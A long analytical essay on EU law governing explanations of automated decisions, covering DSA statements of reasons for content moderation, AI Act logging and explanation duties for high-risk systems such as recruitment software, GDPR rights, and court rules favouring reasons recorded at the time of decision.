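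The same study found that 99.8% of statements cited the platform's terms and only 0.2% cited illegality. Ranucci and colleagues mistake the 99.8% for the share of statements using a catch-all category. The figure refers to the ground for the decision, and a statement based on the terms can still have a specific category, as the woman's does.

Ranucci and colleagues' criticism of the categories is better supported. One of the 17 is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and its subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. Any breach of a platform's rules is also a violation of its terms, so a platform can often choose this vague label without saying anything false. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 sort the policies of 31 services into the categories, it chose this one most often, but that is weak evidence because a human annotator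 agreed with fewer than a third of the model's assignments in a test sample. The overlap is still visible in the form itself, which suggests that stricter enforcement would not be enough without a better form.

Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, studied automation and geography in 439 million statements from eight large social platforms, covering September 2023 to January 2024. Platforms made the vast majority of decisions automatically and applied 99% of them uniformly across the EU and the wider European Economic Area. Automated decisions tended to be faster than manual ones and less often specific to a territory. Platforms may send cases that depend on national law to human reviewers, so this doesn't show that automation causes uniformity. The pattern still raises a concern about comments like the woman's, whose meaning depends on a remark in local politics.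 Platforms don't have to report the language of the content, so researchers can't use the database to check whether automated moderation makes more mistakes in Maltese than in German.

Later data are no more reassuring. The Commission introduced common templates for platforms' periodic transparency reports from July 2025, which made it easier to compare the reports with the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) made this comparison for eight platforms, using 630 million statements from the second half of 2025, and found problems with the quality of all eight platforms' data.

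The counts in platforms' reports and the database often disagreed. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contained about 170,000. X reported almost 21 million such actions and filed no statements for them. Facebook's figures were much closer, at 172 million in its report and 184 million in the database. Where the database has far fewer actions, the platform may have sent users statements without filing them, counted actions differently, or sent no statements at all. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities, and the last would be the most serious for users.

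The information about automation was also unreliable. X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, even though it dated most decisions to the day the user posted the content. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues think platforms may interpret "fully" and "partly" automated differently, and they recommend clearer definitions. Until the Commission supplies them, a user who reads that a decision was "partly automated" cannot tell whether a person looked at her post.

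Platforms must submit statements without undue delay, but the median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. Late submission makes it harder for outsiders to notice a faulty moderation rule while it is still removing posts, though it does not mean that users received their statements late.

### The case against Meta

The Commission's action against Meta has so far focused more on what users can say in their appeals than on what Meta tells them about its decisions. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025) announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not allow users to challenge moderation decisions effectively. Users did not appear to be able to explain their appeals or attach evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok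 and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta disputed the findings and said that it had already made changes, according to Tar's *TikTok, Meta question EU findings of DSA breaches over researchers, user appeals* (2025).

The case ended without a fine. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to implement them (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users who appeal will be able to write their arguments in a text box and attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). Meta will also separate reports of illegal content more clearly from reports of breaches of its terms. That would help to establish whether reports like the forty-three in the woman's case were notices under Article 16.

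A text box is an improvement for a user whose defence is that she was quoting, but she can use it well only if she knows what to rebut. Meta's published commitments do not make its statements of reasons more specific, nor do they specify how Meta will decide the appeals. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that unjustified account suspensions are a large problem and that Meta appears to use automation in handling complaints as well as in moderation. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 complaints across Europe this year, wants Meta to disclose who will examine the new evidence and what part automation will play.

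The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing the case is not a finding that Meta complies with all the rules on reporting content. The Commission can open new proceedings, but it has none under way against Meta over moderation or appeals. The wider investigation continues on other subjects. On 3 December, the Commission announced preliminary findings about scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

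### Models that read the policy

Language models could make specific statements much less work to produce. With a traditional classifier, or a model such as PolicyLM-1.7B that applies a written policy but returns no reasoning, someone has to write the explanation or use a template. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can output the relevant rule and a sentence about the post. When the platform changes a rule, it can edit the policy in the prompt instead of retraining the model.

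This could change what Article 17 requires in practice. A platform that uses a classifier to handle millions of posts can plausibly argue that a template is as specific as reasonably possible. That argument is much weaker if a model has just written a reason for removing the post in question. A court might still accept a template if the platform showed that the model's reasons were often wrong, but the platform would then have to explain why it trusted the model's verdicts.

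OpenAI's description of gpt-oss-safeguard says that the model's raw reasoning is meant for developers and safety practitioners, so it is not intended for the people whose posts a platform removes. OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard from its general-purpose gpt-oss models. It told developers not to show those models' reasoning directly to users, because it may contain invented or harmful content, or information that the model has instructions to leave out of its answer.

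### Should the user see the reasoning?

The best argument for disclosure is that users often have information that the model lacks. The woman knows whom she was quoting and why. If she could read that the model found no exception for quotations, she could point out the mistake in a sentence, and the platform might find the same mistake in thousands of other removals. A dispute body could also examine the original reasons instead of a letter written for the appeal.

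Platforms worry that disclosure helps people evade the rules. Article 17 already addresses the clearest case, spam, by exempting deceptive high-volume commercial content from the requirement to provide a statement. The worry is more serious for harassment. If the woman learned that forty-three reports had decided the verdict, an organised group could learn it too and would know roughly how many members it needed to silence someone. The platform would do better to stop the number of reports from influencing the verdict than to conceal that it does. Evasion is a weaker reason for withholding the rule or the offending passage, because a user who doesn't know what she did wrong can't avoid doing it again.

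A faithful trace can expose the model's mistake, but an unfaithful one could lead the woman to use her appeal to rebut a reason that had no effect on the decision. Either kind could also repeat abusive language or reveal who reported her, and the Act allows identifying the reporter only where strictly necessary. These are good reasons to check and edit what she receives, but not to discard the original, which a reviewer or a court may need later.

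The argument from scale is stronger for producing reasoning than for storing it. The eight platforms in Trujillo and colleagues' study filed about 3.4 million statements a day. If each statement came with a 2,000-character trace, the platforms would add about seven gigabytes of text a day in total, which is very little for companies their size. Producing the reasoning is far more expensive. OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard takes too much time and computing power to run easily on all of a platform's content, and says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. Its own systems use small, fast classifiers to select the content that a reasoning model then assesses.

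A platform could copy this arrangement and run the reasoning model only on posts it is about to restrict. Whether the model's text explains the restriction would depend on which model made the final decision. If the reasoning model can override the classifier, its trace at least comes from the system that decided. If the classifier has already removed the post and the reasoning model only writes the notice, the text is a rationale written afterwards, even if it follows immediately.

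A short statement would probably be the best compromise for most users, provided it identified the passage, the rule and any exception the model rejected. The platform could keep the full trace for whoever reviews a complaint. The DSA permits this but does not require it.

### No logging duty under the AI Act

The AI Act does not fill the gap, because content moderation is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The last category includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but removing hate speech does not normally have that purpose, even when the post is about a councillor. Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to have automatic logging, therefore does not apply to the model that removed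 the woman's comment, and neither does the Act's right to an explanation.

The logging duty would probably not apply to an AI system that helped an outside body decide the user's dispute either, although such a system comes closer to being covered. Annex III includes AI that assists courts in applying the law to the facts, and AI that does similar work in alternative dispute resolution. But the Act's preamble limits this to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties, and a decision under Article 21 of the DSA is not binding.

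## What must high-risk AI systems in the EU log and explain?

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but not their reasoning. The log is for the companies that build and use the system and for the authorities that supervise them. A person who wants to know why a decision went against them has to rely on separate rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Article 86 of the AI Act. The logging duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

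Recruitment is one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. In an invented case, a logistics company advertises for a warehouse planner in March 2028 and receives 300 applications. It screens them with software that came onto the market in January 2028 and runs on another company's hosted language model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such software usually works. The software extracts information from each CV, compares that information with the job description, scores and ranks the applicants, and leaves the final choice to human resources staff. In this case, the recruiter sees only the top 20. One applicant, who has ten years' experience and an unexplained gap of eighteen months, scores 58 out of 100 and comes 41st. Under the Act, the firm that sells the software is the provider and the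 logistics company is the deployer.

### Article 12, clause by clause

The first paragraph of Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's page *Article 12*, says that a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. This design duty falls on the provider. Because the recording must be automatic, events are logged as they happen, and notes that a recruiter using the system types up a week later don't count. The Act does not define "event".

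The second paragraph determines which events matter. It requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and it lists three things that the recorded events must help with:

1. identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification (an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose)
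2. the provider's monitoring of the product once it is on the market
3. the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

For the applicant, a log that serves these purposes might look like this:

| Moment | Log entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The software reads the CV | Application 217, 10:02:11, one section unreadable | Identifying risks |
| The model scores the CV | Model version, prompt version, score 58 | The provider's monitoring |
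| The software ranks the applicants | Rank 41 of 300, shortlist of 20 | Both kinds of monitoring |
| The recruiter approves the shortlist | User 12, 10:31:40, no changes | The deployer's monitoring |

The Act does not prescribe any of these entries for recruitment software. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) found that none of the provisions behind the three purposes requires a record of how a system's components contributed to a result. The rules on monitoring after sale, for example, mention interaction between AI systems, but not between the parts of a single system.

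The third paragraph sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. These are some of the most intrusive systems the Act permits, but even their logs need not contain reasons. The list also omits the similarity score, so an investigator might learn that the system matched a man's face to a suspect's but not how close the match was.

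### Six months

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The text of Article 26 is on the European Commission's page *Article 26*. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires.

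The provider must keep the technical documentation, which describes the system in general, for ten years. Mahale points out that this is twenty times the six-month minimum for the logs. An applicant who learns after eight months that the logistics company shortlisted nobody with a career gap may find that the logs no longer exist, even though the provider still has the technical documentation.

Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs "under their control". If they use a hosted model, they cannot keep its raw reasoning, because the model company does not release it. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with the developers and compliance staff of an Italian bank, describe a wider problem. The firm that builds the recruitment system is legally responsible for the finished product but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the company whose model it uses.

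An authority can demand access to the logs by making a reasoned request. The Act sets no minimum content for the logs of recruitment systems, so the authority will receive whatever the provider chose to record.

### Instructions and human oversight

Under Article 13, providers must make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. According to the European Commission's page *Article 13*, the instructions must describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

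A reasoning trace could be part of that ability, but the words "where applicable" weaken the requirement. It seems that the provider must describe any explanatory features the system has but need not build a particular one. If the system returned only a score, the provider would still have to show that a recruiter could interpret the score properly.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. They must be able to interpret the output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard a recommendation and stop the system. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that keeping a log is a separate duty, so a company could log a system perfectly even if nobody was able to control it.

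Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can settle a yes-or-no legal question only if it labels events in the law's terms and records the relation on which the answer depends. The entry for 10:31:40 shows that the recruiter approved the shortlist, but not whether she had the authority to change it or enough time to look at the applicants below the cut-off. In his other example, a firm has two AI agents. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A log showing that each agent did only what it was allowed to do cannot establish whether the second agent's message contained information from the first.

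Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer such questions from different kinds of record, but he has not reported results. He accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12, but argues that it may be useless as evidence of the oversight that Article 14 requires.

### The postponement

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than a week before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they come under the product laws in Annex I, as most high-risk medical software does.

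The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to missing standards and guidance and to the slow appointment of national authorities. The missing guidance included the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. These were due on 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

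Many products will stay outside the rules for longer. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a product on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without any of the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The logistics company's software has to keep logs because its maker launched it in January 2028. It would have been exempt if the maker had launched it in November 2027 and made no significant design changes since. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change, in which case the exemption would not last long for products of this kind.

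Products under Annex I may also get a permanent reduction in their obligations. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, includes a new power for the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15, including Article 12, where a product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects.

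### The draft standards

Providers will look for the details in harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's *Official Journal* has listed a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers.

The Act leaves the content of a log to a standard, but the Commission's request for that standard adds almost nothing to Article 12. The request's whole specification, which Mahale quotes, is 32 words long and requires the standards bodies to cover all the elements of Article 12.

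Two standards are supposed to fill the gap. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 refers to it and adapts it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical specification, and an annex in the European one links that specification to the Act's requirements.

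Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 had become a harmonised standard by the autumn of 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June, and *Artificial intelligence*, the page for it from the German standards body DIN, lists the German version as a project based on that draft. The consultation on prEN 18229-1 closed on 20 August. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared and the rest were still in development. The standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

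Both logging standards focus on events. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes ISO/IEC 24970 as providing requirements and an information model for "logging of events in AI systems", for use alongside a risk management system. The free sample of the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), contains the table of contents, the scope and the first definitions. Its main chapter opens with a clause called "Concept of event". Later clauses cover identifying which events to log, continually reassessing that choice, and storing and protecting the records. The draft then groups events by the purposes in Article 12, with a separate clause for remote biometric identification.

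No heading in the standard's table of contents mentions reasoning, explanations or the steps of a decision. A broader heading could still cover a duty to log reasoning, but such a duty would probably be mentioned in one. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, says the standard distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as a different user or environment. This suggests that an event is a change in the system or its surroundings, a description that fits a sentence in a trace poorly.

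### Does the trace have to be in the log?

A log of events is enough under the narrow reading of Article 12. Mahale searched the Act's provisions on high-risk documentation and record-keeping and found that the words "reasoning", "agentic" and "orchestration" do not occur. "Step" occurs once, referring to a step in developing the system. The list of four items for biometric systems also supports this reading, since it was an obvious place to require reasons if lawmakers wanted them logged.

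The wider reading relies on the word "traceability". An AI agent that searches files, calls tools and passes tasks to other agents can cause harm halfway through a task, and a log of its final output would not show it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore argues that an agent's audit trail has to reconstruct a long chain of decisions and actions. It says regulators in several countries, including China, are converging on that standard. In their checklist for Article 12, Punzi and colleagues similarly ask whether the logs allow a full reconstruction of each event. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that this is hard when several agents share a decision, because no single log contains the whole decision.

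This wider reading is reasonable for agents, because Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. But it mostly supports keeping a step-level record of the agent's actions, which need not include its reasoning trace. For example, a log could record that the recruitment software opened the CV, queried a database of qualifications and received no result, without including the text the model wrote between those actions.

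*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes a different approach. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient because many serious failures arise between people and the system. Its proposed log would record:

- when authority passes between a person and the system
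- the role that the system is supposed to have, and the role it actually plays
- the points at which somebody exercises oversight
- misunderstandings and how people repair them
- signs that the person and the system are working from the same information
- who owns the final decision

For the logistics company, this log would show that the software was supposed to assist the recruiter but in practice chose the shortlist, because she approved it unchanged. This finding would be more useful to the applicant than most traces, and an investigator could establish it without knowing anything about the model.

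The proposal is less convincing as an account of what Article 12 already requires. The Act requires only one record of human involvement, the identity of the people who verify a biometric match, and only for biometric systems. The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. These examples show what the extra fields would capture, but they don't test whether such logs prevent failures. A chatbot that answers questions about fares also would not normally be high-risk under the Act. The strongest legal basis for the proposal is the deployer's duty to monitor the system, because an employer, for example, can hardly monitor oversight that leaves no record.

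The text supports the narrow reading, with some allowance for agents whose intermediate actions create risks. A provider may choose to log the trace, and occasionally it may have to. Suppose its risk assessment finds that the model sometimes penalises applicants for time spent caring for relatives, and the provider uses the traces to detect this. The passages that show the problem would then be relevant to identifying a risk to fundamental rights, which is the first of Article 12's purposes. The duty to log them would come from the provider's own method of managing risk, since Article 12 contains no general rule that reasoning must be logged.

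### Logging every step may not reveal the cause

Even a log with an entry for every step can leave the cause of a decision unclear. Mahale shows this with a four-step chain simple enough to work out by hand. Steps 1 and 3 are coin tosses that affect nothing. Step 2 retrieves a value that is equally likely to be 1 or 0. Step 4 copies that value with 90% probability and otherwise reverses it. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4. In the run under investigation, both gave 1, so the outcome was 1.

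An investigator could redraw step 2, the retrieval, and rerun step 4. Over many repetitions the outcome would average 0.5, a fall of 0.5, so the retrieval appears to matter. But if she redraws step 1 and reruns everything after it, the retrieval changes too, and the average outcome again falls by 0.5. Her test therefore gives step 1, which did nothing, the same score as the retrieval, which mattered most.

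If the log contains the random numbers that the system used, she can separate them by redrawing one step while keeping the later chance events the same. Redrawing step 1 now changes nothing, and redrawing step 2 still lowers the outcome by 0.5 on average. But on the one run in ten where step 4 reversed the retrieval, the two cancel out, and the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returned. The test then gives exactly zero for a step that did have an effect.

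Mahale has not tried the method on a working system, and real chains are far less tidy. The arithmetic still shows that some questions about causes need data that Article 12 doesn't require. A language model also uses random numbers to choose its words, and a provider that relies on a hosted model may be unable to get them.

### The applicant's rights under the GDPR

Article 12 gives the rejected applicant no right to see the log. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, is more useful to him. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

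The logistics company probably couldn't defend itself by saying that its recruiter made the decision, because she never saw the applications below the top 20. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A score that determines which applications the recruiter sees looks much the same.

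In its judgment of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court explained what "meaningful information" includes. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the automated process would satisfy this requirement.

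The Court has considered something close to a step-by-step explanation and rejected it as a way of informing the person affected, so the logistics company could not meet its duty by sending the applicant a long trace. A summary would have to be true as well as plausible, because the duty is to explain what was "actually applied". A letter that gave his lack of recent experience as the reason would fall short if the career gap had lowered his score and recent experience had made no difference. Of the rules covered so far, this one comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation.

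The Court also suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is ablation, or something close to it. The company could remove the gap from the CV, rerun the model many times and report that the score rises from 58 to an average of 74, enough for the shortlist. This requires the original CV, the prompt and the same version of the model, but no trace. An ordinary event log can help identify these if it records the versions and the company still has access to them.

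If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right of access. National law cannot exclude access in every case involving a trade secret. The judgment concerned a credit score and does not settle how much a company must find out about a language model whose workings it can't observe. A company that doesn't know what influenced its model will struggle to explain the principles actually applied.

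### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right is much weaker when a person actually makes the decision. If the recruiter had read all 300 applications and used the scores only as a guide, the decision would not have been solely automated, and the applicant would have to turn to Article 86 of the AI Act.

*Article 86*, on the European Commission's website, entitles people affected by certain decisions to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer must have based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

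Mahale argues that this right does not cover how the system produced its output. The employer would have to tell the applicant that the software ranked him 41st, that the recruiter consulted the ranking, and that she preferred people with more recent experience, but it would not have to explain the score of 58. This reading fits the law's wording well when the recruiter has her own reasons, but less well when she simply adopts the ranking, because the main elements of the decision are then whatever produced the ranking. The duty also falls on the employer, although the software's maker is more likely to know how the score was produced.

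Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an opinion piece arguing that Article 86 therefore remains secondary to the GDPR right and may have limited practical impact. It is probably most useful in cases like this one, where a person makes the decision and an AI system influences it.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

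Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the 2026 amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Mahale concludes that for sixteen months people have a right to an explanation, but nobody has to keep the records that might support one. The deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them has also been postponed, so many wouldn't know to ask.

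The right may have less effect during those months than this suggests. Article 6(2), which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in a postponed section, so an employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk under Annex III until 2 December 2027. But Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

The exemption for older products is a bigger obstacle. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to "operators" of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. The Act defines operators to include deployers, so the exemption, read literally, frees an employer using any of today's recruitment products from Article 86 as well as from the logging duties. But the amendment's preamble discusses the exemption in terms of continuing to sell products without new obligations or certification,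 and if lawmakers had wanted to delay a personal right, they could have listed it among the postponed provisions. Until a court decides, someone rejected in 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR where it applies. The exemption doesn't affect the applicant in the example, because the software came onto the market after the postponed date.

### Keeping traces without keeping too much

The GDPR also limits the personal data the company may store. The data must be relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose (data minimisation), and the company may not keep them in identifiable form for longer than it needs them. The AI Act leaves these rules in place, and data protection law overrides the Act's minimum periods for keeping logs where the two differ. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) therefore recommends a deletion policy that retains only necessary records.

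A full reasoning trace is harder to justify than an event log because it can repeat most of the CV and add guesses about the applicant. If the model wrote that an eighteen-month gap "may indicate illness", the company now holds speculation about the applicant's health, and the GDPR protects health data more strictly than ordinary personal data. The company holds similar material on the other 299 applicants, most of whom will never complain. It can't cite Article 12 as its reason for keeping the trace, because Article 12 doesn't require one.

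The company may also need the traces to explain the decision truthfully or defend it in court, and the GDPR allows an exception to the right to erasure for data needed in legal claims. It won't know who accepts the result until the time for complaints has passed, so it can't delete those people's traces before then. A defensible policy would be to store traces separately from the event log, let very few people read them, and delete them after that time unless a dispute has begun.

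Removing sensitive passages immediately would better satisfy data minimisation, but it could destroy evidence. A data protection officer would most want to delete the remark about illness, which is the passage the applicant would most need for a discrimination claim.

He may be able to obtain the trace if the company keeps it. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017) the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script are the candidate's personal data. The same reasoning seems to apply to a model's comments on a CV, though trade secrets and other people's rights may limit access. Companies that expect such requests have reason to write prompts more carefully, but also to avoid storing traces.

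## Why do courts and auditors prefer reasons recorded at the time?

When someone challenges a government decision, judges in the US, England and the EU generally hold the public body to the reasons it gave when it acted. Inspectors of drug laboratories and reviewers of medical claims have similar rules for data and notes. They all prefer early records because someone writing a later account knows things that the decision-maker did not, including how the decision turned out, who complained and which explanation would be most convenient. They also know that an early record can be false.

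The court rules apply to public bodies, so they don't bind the platform that removed the woman's post or the logistics company that rejected the applicant. They would bind a council that used a language model to assess housing applications. None of the rules requires a step-by-step record.

### Chenery and the grounds an agency gave

The American rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company paid about $328,000 for 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganise it. The reorganisation would have turned those shares into stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC found no fraud, but it would approve the plan only if the managers gave up the shares at cost plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles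 the courts had already set for trustees.

The Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. By then the SEC had a better argument, that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule for managers who control the timing. The Court agreed that the SEC could have made such a rule, but the SEC had not done so, and the Court would judge it only by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

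Appeal courts treat lower courts more generously than agencies, and will uphold a correct result that rests on a wrong reason. The Court explained that an appeal judge can supply the right legal ground herself, but cannot make a policy judgement for the SEC, because Congress entrusted that judgement to the SEC. The *Yale Law Journal* article *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* likewise argues that the rule reflects more than distrust of agencies' lawyers. By the same logic, if a housing officer approved a model's recommendation without thinking about it, a rationale that the model wrote afterwards could not replace the judgement the officer never made.

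Three justices dissented. Justice Black thought the SEC's grounds were clear enough and that the Court was merely demanding more words. Later events partly supported his view. The SEC refused the managers again, with new reasons, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the second refusal in 1947. The rule had delayed the outcome by four years and left the managers no better off, although it did require the SEC to make and defend the policy judgement itself.

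### Adding detail and adding reasons

An agency may still explain itself more fully later. The U.S. Supreme Court's *DACA Decision* (2020), or *Regents*, concerned a programme that shielded about 700,000 people who had come to the US as children from deportation. In 2017, Acting Secretary of Homeland Security Elaine Duke ended the programme on the sole ground that it was unlawful. A district court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department a chance to expand on it. Nine months after Duke's decision, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, let it stand, arguing that the programme was unlawful, that it was at least legally doubtful, and that there were policy grounds for ending it, such as sending a message of firm enforcement.

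The Court refused to consider the second and third reasons. An agency can elaborate on its original reason, or make a new decision with new reasons and whatever procedure the law requires, but it can't attach new reasons to the old decision. Duke's reason alone was not enough to uphold the decision, because even if it was unlawful to give these people work permits and other benefits, she had not explained why she was also ending their protection from deportation.

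The justices in the majority wanted the public to be able to respond promptly to an agency's reasons. They also wanted some assurance that the reasons were not just convenient positions for a lawsuit, and they did not want litigants and courts to have to deal with reasons that kept changing. Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule should restrain lawyers arguing in court, not the head of the agency. The majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker".

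By this test, more detail about why the woman's comment broke rule H2.f would have been elaboration, but the unclear intention cited in the letter from the ninth day was a new reason. A reviewer handling a complaint may well be entitled to decide afresh, but should then tell her that the letter explains a second decision, not the removal.

### An early reason that was contrived

A public body can also give a false reason at the time. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2019) reviewed a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Secretary of Commerce said he was responding to a Justice Department request for data to enforce the Voting Rights Act.

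The government eventually added more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record. These pages showed that the Secretary had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, apparently without any thought of voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director tried two other offices before the Justice Department's civil rights division became involved, and Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the request that the Justice Department then sent them. The Court concluded that the only stated reason seemed contrived, and the decision went back to the Secretary.

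The Court stressed that such cases are rare. Judges normally consider only the explanation the agency gave at the time, and they do not reject it merely because the agency had unstated reasons as well. Justice Thomas, dissenting in part, thought even this exception was dangerous because opponents of almost any policy can allege a hidden motive and demand documents to prove it.

This standard would be fairly lenient towards the trace in the woman's case. If the model really applied rule H2.f and the forty-three reports also influenced it, omitting the reports from the trace would not be enough to overturn the decision. The outcome might differ if the rule had not really influenced the decision.

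The case also shows why investigators want more than one early document. The official memorandum looked adequate by itself. The judges found the mismatch by comparing it with papers that officials had written earlier, for other purposes.

### England and the EU

The leading English case is *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, which the Court of Appeal decided in November 1995. A man who had moved from Greece applied for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece for corroboration, received no reply and turned him down. Five or six months after the decision letter, when he had already gone to court, an officer swore that the real reason was that the man had accommodation available in Greece.

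The Court of Appeal quashed the decision. Officials may give later evidence to clarify their reasons and, in exceptional cases, to correct them, for instance where a typist has left out a word. They should not use it to contradict or fundamentally change what they said before. The applicant did not dispute the officer's good faith, but that made no difference.

The England and Wales High Court's judgment in *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001) quotes part of the reasoning for this preference at length. People need reasons to decide whether to bring a challenge, and officials who can rewrite theirs have less incentive to be careful. If courts accepted rewritten reasons, claimants would also want to cross-examine officials about whether the "true" reasons were second thoughts, which would make hearings longer and more expensive.

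In *Nash* itself, the judge accepted the college's late reasons, though "not without considerable hesitation". An art student had appealed over her second-year grades, and a committee spent about a day and a half on the case. The college's first letter discussed only some inconsistencies in its own records. A fuller letter arrived three months later, just after she had filed her claim. The judge considered whether the new reasons were consistent with the old ones, whether the whole committee had really held them, how much time had passed and whether the college had written them to defend itself in court. He also took into account that the grades could have had only a marginal effect on her degree. He would have expected much closer scrutiny in an asylum case.

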